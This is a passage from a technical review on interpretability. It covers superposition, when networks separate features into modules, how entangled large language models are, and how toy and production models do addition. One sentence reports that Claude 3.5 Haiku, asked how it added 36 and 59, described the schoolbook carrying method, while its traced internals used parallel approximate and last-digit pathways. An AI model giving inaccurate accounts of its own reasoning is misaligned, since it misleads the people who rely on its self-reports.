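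A network needs far fewer neurons to store features than to compute with them. If it only has to represent features, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An estimate of how many features a model stores is therefore a poor guide to how many it can compute with.

All these results assume that only a few features are present at once. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how the required width depends on that number for random feature directions. If k of m features are present, and k is much smaller than m, a shared vector needs a width of about c·k·log m for every pairwise AND to be read from it. The constant c is 2 if it is enough that all the outputs are usually right, and 4 if the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. The constants differ because many ANDs depend on the same few readings, so one bad reading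 causes many errors at once. A poor choice of bias raises the two constants to 8 and 16.

### Does training find these solutions?

A construction doesn't show what training will produce, and the first small test case was misleading. Braun and colleagues had built a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with 50 neurons. It had a lower loss than the naive solution, which computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the design accidentally mixed a little of each input into the target outputs for the others. The network's advantage came from this mixture and disappeared when they removed it. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level.

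*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) kept the clean version of the task and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again learned only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the naive solution.

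Suppose that 50 outputs each have an error e and the other 50 have none. Spreading the error evenly over all 100 outputs, at e/√2 each, keeps the sum of squares at 50e² but cuts the sum of fourth powers from 50e⁴ to 25e⁴. A fourth-power loss therefore favors spreading the error. Every tested power above 2 led to sharing.

In the resulting network, each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve combinations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on a second input's neurons. The strongest output was always the one for the second input, so the combination of active neurons identifies the input.

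Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error. It also had biases and a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove small amounts of interference and may explain the difference. Whether a network computes in superposition depends on the loss and its design as well as on the shortage of neurons. Language models are trained on yet another loss, so neither experiment shows whether they compute in superposition.

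### Separation when the data fill the corners

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, asked when a network with plenty of neurons should still mix. Their theorem concerns a network that encodes several one-dimensional quantities linearly and must recover them exactly by another linear map. It assumes that

- there are more neurons than quantities;
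- activations are never negative;
- the network minimises the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

One neuron that encodes s₁ + s₂ can have a lower activation penalty than two neurons that encode s₁ and s₂ separately, depending on which values occur together. Suppose both quantities range from −1 to 1, with mean zero and no correlation. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1 to keep its activation from going negative. If s₁ and s₂ can both be −1 on the same input, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2. The penalties differ only in their bias terms, which are 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate neurons and 2² = 4 for the mixed one, so separation has the lower penalty. But if the data lack inputs where both quantities are near −1, and s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. Its bias term is then 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing has the lower penalty.

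The full theorem allows for correlations. For two quantities with their means subtracted, and with signs chosen so that neither reaches further below zero than above it, the best representation is modular if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The minimum runs over the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average over it. Surprisingly, the size of the weight penalty makes no difference. Nor do the quantities have to be statistically independent, as earlier theory had assumed. What matters most is whether the data reach the extreme combinations, and Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point turned the best solution from modular to mixed.

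The idea was tested on networks outside the theorem's assumptions. One network took an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the activity and weight penalties were applied and the two answers were independent, separate neurons came to represent region and position. Removing corner combinations of region and position from the training data made neurons mix the two, while removing the diagonal combinations did not. Without the penalties, the network did not separate region from position even when they were independent.

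The theorem holds only if there are more neurons than features, so it can't show that a network in superposition will separate its features, however well the data cover the corners. When there are enough neurons, the theorem seems to favour separating rare features. Two features that are usually absent are usually at their minimum together, so the corner that matters is the most common case.

### Noise and sparse weights

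Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, is standard in large-scale training, but it does little to prevent mixing. In the earlier example, a layer's two neurons held 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a − 0.8b instead of a and b. The squared weights sum to 2 in both versions, so the penalty is the same.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that noise can do better, depending on its type. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs, and added noise to each activation h with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With one hidden layer, the noise adds on average

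σ² Σ w²|h|^α

to the squared error, where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over the connections leaving the hidden neurons. If α is 0, the noise is equally strong everywhere and the expression reduces to weight decay. As expected, the network mixed its inputs. If α is 1, as in the Poisson statistics that roughly describe some biological neurons, or 2, larger activations are noisier. The networks then split into four separate channels.

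A mixed network can produce the right answer because unwanted contributions from the other three inputs cancel. Noise that grows with activation disrupts this cancellation, so the network does better without those contributions. Dropout has a similar effect, because switching off a neuron at random causes an error proportional to its activation. This may be why Filan and colleagues' image networks were more clustered when trained with dropout.

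Stronger noise increased separation, but it also increased error. Purely linear networks separated only in special cases, and networks with tanh or sigmoid activations separated much less than those with ReLU. Qian and colleagues also found that the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close together in every dimension. By the researchers' formula, if ten points per dimension were enough, a network with four inputs would need around 40,000 examples, and one with ten inputs around 100 billion.

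Unlike weight decay, the usual sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. This sum is 2 for the neurons that hold a and b separately and 2.8 for the rotated pair, so the L1 penalty discourages this kind of mixing.

Shi and colleagues measured how weight penalties affect modularity in their network for five arithmetic rules, which has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Their modularity score M is higher when the influence of the important weights is concentrated on fewer rules. Without a penalty, the median scores for the weights entering the three hidden layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With a moderate L1 penalty, the score for the deepest hidden layer rose to 0.883 by the end of training. Doubling the penalty did not raise it further (0.874). A squared-weight penalty of the same nominal strength produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers.

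The weights entering the first layer stayed only weakly specialised at every strength. All five rules start from the same inputs, so early weights can be useful for several rules, and Shi and colleagues suggest that later layers make the rules easier to separate. A network can therefore be modular near its outputs but share weights between rules near its inputs, so testing a method only on the later layers would cover only the easier part of the problem.

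They also showed that the parts were reusable. When they fed the output of the part for a + b into the part for multiplication, the combination computed a(a + b) without any retraining. The researchers did this routing themselves, a step that Csordás and colleagues' networks failed to learn.

"Sparsity" thus has opposite effects depending on what is sparse. Sparse features, which are rarely present, encourage mixing, while a penalty that leaves only sparse connections discourages it. Penalising activations can also remove superposition. Elhage and colleagues easily removed it from their toy networks this way, but the loss rose because the networks no longer represented the less important features.

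### How the conditions differ at scale

Modular toy networks usually meet several of the conditions for separation at once, and language-model training meets few of them:

| Condition favouring separation | Typical modular toy network | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons than functions | Yes: Shi and colleagues used 900 hidden neurons for five rules | Probably not: Adler and Shavit put the features of large models at hundreds of millions or more |
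| Functions often needed together | Yes: every input has a target for every rule | No: most features are absent from most text |
| Data that cover the combinations | Yes: researchers can sample the inputs independently | Only a tiny fraction of combinations ever appear |
| Training that makes mixing costly | Often: an L1 penalty, noise or a penalty on long connections | Usually weight decay, often without dropout |

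The first two differences probably matter most, because together they create the conditions for superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only modest public profiles, even though each presumably appears in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). At p = 0.000001, sharing is about a million times better than dropping one of the features, according to the two-feature formula. The advantage is smaller in a real model, where each feature shares its dimensions with many others and their interference accumulates, but rarity still clearly favors sharing.

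These differences come from the task and the training, not from size itself. Toy networks mix heavily when researchers give them many rare features and too few neurons, so testing a method on entangled networks does not require a large model. The theory also doesn't imply that a language model mixes everything, since common and important features may still get their own dimensions, as they did in the toy networks. How much mixing to expect depends on how many features a model uses, how often each occurs and which occur together, and nobody knows these things for a production model.

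## How entangled are large language models?

Researchers can't calculate how much a production model should mix its computations without knowing its features, but they can measure the effects of mixing. For example, they can check whether a neuron responds to several things, or whether they can remove one skill without damaging the others. Language models heavily reuse individual neurons and directions, but broad kinds of task, such as grammar and arithmetic, rely most on different neurons. Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with at most 123 billion parameters. The companies behind the most capable models don't publish the weights, so applying these results to those models is an extrapolation.

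### Shared neurons and crowded outputs

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared which neurons in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, were most active on different classes of text. On a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the top 30% of neurons for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for random sets of that size. The 60% figure probably overstates the mixing, because a neuron that responded only to film reviews would be active on both classes and count as polysemantic.

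*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for small sets of neurons that a simple classifier could use to detect a given feature. Many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, and the first quarter of the MLP layers seemed to use much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as Python code, although according to the paper nobody can yet establish this conclusively. In larger models, some features had their own neurons, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same, so size alone doesn't make every feature more or less mixed.

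*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings and refine the explanations step by step. These explanations predicted the neuron's activations better than ones written in a single pass. Some of the improvement may come from the refinement, but the result still suggests that one description of a neuron is often not enough.

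In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured superposition at the output of language models. The last matrix in a model has one row for each token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000 rows in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is about 1/64.

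They connect this to scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as it grows. In a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy network, they controlled how many features shared dimensions. When the network represented only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When it represented all the features with overlaps, the loss came mainly from interference and fell as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction.

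The overlap itself is unsurprising, because random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The output matrix also doesn't show how the middle layers compute. The match in scaling is better evidence, though the toy network has no transformer layers and other causes could produce a similar exponent. For interpretability, the most worrying result may be that toy networks of equal width had a lower loss when they used more superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest encouraging superposition to make language models more efficient, which would probably also make them harder to separate into parts.

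### Cutting out one skill

If each skill had its own neurons, anyone could make a specialised model by deleting the neurons for other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, starting with a toy task. Each input had six switches and 18 other bits, three for each switch. The network had to output whether the number of 1s among the active switches' bits was odd or even. Its training data included inputs with each switch active alone, with the first three active together, and with the last three active together.

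The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first three switches together, and briefly retrained the network on that combination. Even after removing as many neurons as possible, they could often recover some accuracy on the other combination. The two skills were much more entangled in some training runs than in others. Further training on the first combination, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, removed the second skill so thoroughly that the researchers could not recover it.

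They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the neurons with the lowest importance scores for Python raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python repaired most of the damage. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost random neurons did just as well, so the scores had evidently not identified a set of "Python neurons".

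This is weaker evidence than the toy result. Retraining can either rebuild a skill or uncover what is left of it, and predicting Python files also draws on English, arithmetic and other skills. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned language models could still do. The experiment therefore suggests that the ability is spread widely, but not that it shares neurons with other abilities.

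### When the rest of the model reacts

Even if researchers find the right part of a model, removing that part may not show what it does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind while it completed factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

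The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though damage should spread to later layers. After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The model had trained without dropout, which an earlier hypothesis had proposed as the source of such self-repair.

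Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes overcorrected. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies what remains.

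Backups can also be hard to find in advance. Researchers already knew of eight backup heads in GPT-2 small for a task of choosing between two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, and a backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure was 94%.

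"Backup" may be the wrong word, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, giving one or two neurons the values they would have for the opposite kind of statement cut the preference for the right answer by more than half. The researchers then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons and measured the contribution E of parts further downstream:

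E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 1 the model runs normally, at 0 the neurons carry no true-or-false signal, and at −1 their signal is reversed. Suppose a downstream neuron has own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally it contributes −2, so it opposes the answer. Without the signal it contributes +1. The neuron follows the same rule throughout, but comparing only those two cases would make it look as if a backup had switched on.

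Ahmad and colleagues found that the response changed roughly linearly with the strength of the signal, and the same lines predicted the response at intermediate strengths. A backup that activates only after a failure would do nothing until the signal dropped below some level. Of the 81 downstream parts they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. They had chosen parts that promote or suppress words about truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also tested only one true-or-false task, so it is unclear whether the same rule explains the noisy repair that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text. On either account, the effect of an ablation partly reflects how other parts respond.

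### Circles instead of single directions

Some features are also hard to split into single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are about 51° apart, so neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Deleting the direction for Monday would therefore also damage the representation of Tuesday, so it is more natural to treat the whole plane as one unit.

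In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days on the circle represent times in between, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle had seven separate states. Moving a late-layer activation around the circle changed the output more smoothly. In web text, activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

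Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted its position on the weekday circle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour, while moving it in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore looks entangled when individual days are compared, because their directions overlap, but it keeps days as a group nearly separate from hours.

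### Different neurons for different kinds of task

The best evidence for modularity concerns much larger parts of a model. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argued that to use language successfully in real life, models would need separate modules for linguistic skill and other kinds of thinking, as in the human brain. Next-word prediction alone seemed insufficient to teach them the other kinds. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a division had appeared anyway. It used six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

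For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They gave each MLP neuron a score:

score = (activation on prompt 1 − activation on prompt 2) × (sensitivity of the answer to the neuron)

This method estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for every neuron. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in the top 0.1% for both tasks divided by the number in the top 0.1% for either. Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different domains by 3.0%.

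To check that the neurons mattered, they took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was clearest for language, where replacing the neurons' activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in other domains. For social reasoning alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

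Grouping the tasks by their neurons recovered the four domains much more accurately than grouping them by the similarity of their prompts. This suggests that shared vocabulary, which is common within a domain and could create the pattern without shared reasoning, isn't the full explanation. GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language tasks and all the others.

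The method may make the models look more modular than they are, for two reasons. First, any neuron that responds equally to both prompts, such as one that recognises an addition problem, scores zero, so the comparison leaves out neurons that the prompts share. Second, the ablation sets neurons to values that favour the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set them to their average values in Qwen2.5-32B, physical reasoning fell by only 1.8 points within its domain, compared with 14.9, so the model can mostly do without these neurons even though they can carry the answer.

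Earlier work supports the division between language and reasoning more strongly than the divisions within reasoning. A 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, as described by Han and colleagues, used a method from brain imaging to find language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depend on them. The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. In 2026, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for grammar and word meaning are partly separate from those for reasoning and knowledge.

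The six models in the main study are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the MLP neurons. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This makes them structurally more modular, but developers adopted the design mainly to save computation. An expert does not necessarily have an identifiable function, just as Béna and Goodman's separately wired modules did not always specialise.

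### Why both findings can be true

The separation between domains fades as the sets of neurons grow. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons chosen per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
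| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Two random selections of 5% of neurons would overlap by only about 2.6% by chance, so most of the 10.2% overlap is real sharing. The most important neurons for each domain are largely distinct, while a much larger number of less important neurons serve several domains. These shared neurons matter, since interfering with the top 5% for one domain lowers performance in other domains by 16.6 points.

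A neuron can also be polysemantic without linking two domains. For example, a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns within arithmetic would count as mixed in a study of neurons but specialised in a study of domains. Even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so a domain is more like a group of loosely related mechanisms than a single module.

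Separation between domains is useful for coarse jobs, such as finding out which broad ability a model is using. Removing an ability completely is harder, because the less important neurons are shared. Most interpretability methods aim at something finer and need separation at a different scale:

- **Circuit finding** needs a small set of heads or neurons to account for one behaviour, and needs the rest of the model not to hide the effect of removing them. Polysemantic neurons and self-repair both cause trouble here.
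- **Sparse autoencoders**, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, can tolerate mixed neurons. They need features that are separable as directions and rarely present together, and a circle of weekdays fits this only awkwardly.
- **Parameter decomposition**, which splits the weights into components, can tolerate both mixed neurons and features that span several dimensions. It needs each input to depend on only a few of the components, even if each component is spread over many neurons.

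## Do algorithms found in toy networks reappear in large language models?

Addition is a good test case because researchers know in detail how some toy networks add, and language models learn to add from ordinary text. Large models represent numbers on circles, much as the toy networks do. But nobody has found a toy network's whole addition algorithm in a large model, and the parts researchers have found fit more than one explanation.

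### Adding by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. It had learned an algorithm that researchers now call the clock.

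The network places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going all the way round the circle takes care of the wrapping. Because the network holds cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, it needs two identities from trigonometry to add them:

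cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the output weights can store them.

The steps are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. At frequency 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1, the correct answer to 10 + 3 on a clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin. With 113 numbers, the closest neighbours would score 0.998.

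Using more frequencies solves this problem. At frequency 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, and the answers 12 and 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (3 and 11) get 1. The network for addition modulo 113 used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation thoroughly. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output lowered the loss by 70%. When they instead edited the neurons' activations to remove the ten directions that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. Few explanations of any neural network are this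 complete. But the work took a lot of manual effort on one tiny network, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits.

### A small change, a different algorithm

Even for modular addition, the clock is only one of several solutions. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other always had to give both inputs equal weight. Both networks placed numbers on circles, but the one with ordinary attention used the clock, while the other used a procedure the researchers named the pizza.

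The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum give points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, and it never has to multiply the two inputs together. The final score is the clock's score times an extra factor:

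|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is near zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network therefore needs several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4% and the clock network's was 100%.

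The clock and pizza algorithms are easy to confuse. When the researchers isolated single circles in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit.

Zhong and colleagues also gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in near-perfect circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. So the results from toy networks are not a strong reason to expect the clock in a model with dozens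 of layers.

An algorithm can also go unnoticed because researchers analyse it in the wrong terms. Transformers can also learn to multiply modulo 113, and earlier analyses suggested that they used a messier method involving all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artefact of listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so you can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the analysis then shows a few clean frequencies. Researchers could find the right order here because they knew the mathematics of the task.

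### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so circles might seem useless for it. But decimal digits do wrap, since the last digit returns to 0 after 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models: GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that a model represents a number a as a combination of

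a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This gives one straight line and four circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit. In the sum 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324° on the period-10 circle. These angles add to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. The line and the circle with the longest period can give the approximate size of the answer.

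To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's approximation of the original one. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. For comparison, they patched in the full original activations, and also an approximation from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whatever they mean. The table gives the largest effect at any layer:

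| Task | Full activations | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect and clearly beats PCA. It does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most informative, because the answer is simply *a*. If the helix captured all the information the model represents about a number, it should have been enough to repeat that number.

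In GPT-J, 17 of the 448 attention heads had 80% of the effect of all 448 together, and 20 had 84%. Eleven of those 20 mainly move the two numbers, a and b, to the last position in the text, five help write the answer, and four do some of both. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn it into the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock, but they couldn't isolate how GPT-J gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. The clock and the pizza differ in this step, since both start with numbers on circles and end with waves in a + b. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking, for example, whether the score of the right answer depended on a − b. Finding the circles in GPT-J therefore does not show whether it uses the clock, the pizza or some other algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock may be one of several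 methods working together. The a + b helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate at addition, with 98% against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to even numbers, certain remainders or patterns of digits. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs 158 because that answer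 has the highest total score.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. The researchers then disabled the neurons one type at a time. On sums that the rule covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on other sums. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the model may not use these categories.

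They also argue that a genuine algorithm would always be right, whereas the models make mistakes. This argument is weak because a clock algorithm with noisy circles would make mistakes too.

The two accounts are compatible at least some of the time, because "wave" and "rule" describe the same neuron before and after its activation function. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a + b that has period 10 and peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Once the activation function has removed the low values, the neuron looks like a rule for sums whose last digit is near 5. A neuron whose input has a much longer period looks like a rule for a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of such waves and straight lines. The modelled inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones.

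Researchers still dispute how the neurons work together. "Algorithm" is a fair description if GPT-J first builds one representation of the sum and later neurons read the answer from it, whereas "bag of heuristics" is better if each neuron responds to the inputs in its own way and the right answer gets the most support from them combined. The a + b helix favours the first description, but many separate contributions could also add up to something that looks like a helix. Nobody has isolated the step that would decide between the two descriptions.

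### Two pathways in a production model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using attribution graphs. These graphs, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, map how features influence one another in a replacement model.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two main pathways that run in parallel in Haiku. The first is imprecise and leads from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The second uses only the last digits. What the researchers call a lookup-table feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, including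 carrying the 1.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the final 6 of the volume number to the final 9 of the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Csordás and colleagues had looked for this kind of reuse in small networks but found separate adders for separate inputs. In this respect, the production model is more modular than those toy networks.

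The evidence comes from a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides some independent support. It describes single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum, or whether the sum is even. These are ordinary neurons in the original model, so such features are probably not an artefact of the replacement model.

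All three accounts separate the rough size of the answer from its last digit:

| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Straight line and circle with period 100 | Neurons for ranges of results | Features such as "near 92" |
| Last digit | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Features such as "6 and 9" |
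| Main gap | How the a + b helix is made | Whether the rules form a larger procedure | Most of the model's other activity |

### The same circles, put to different uses

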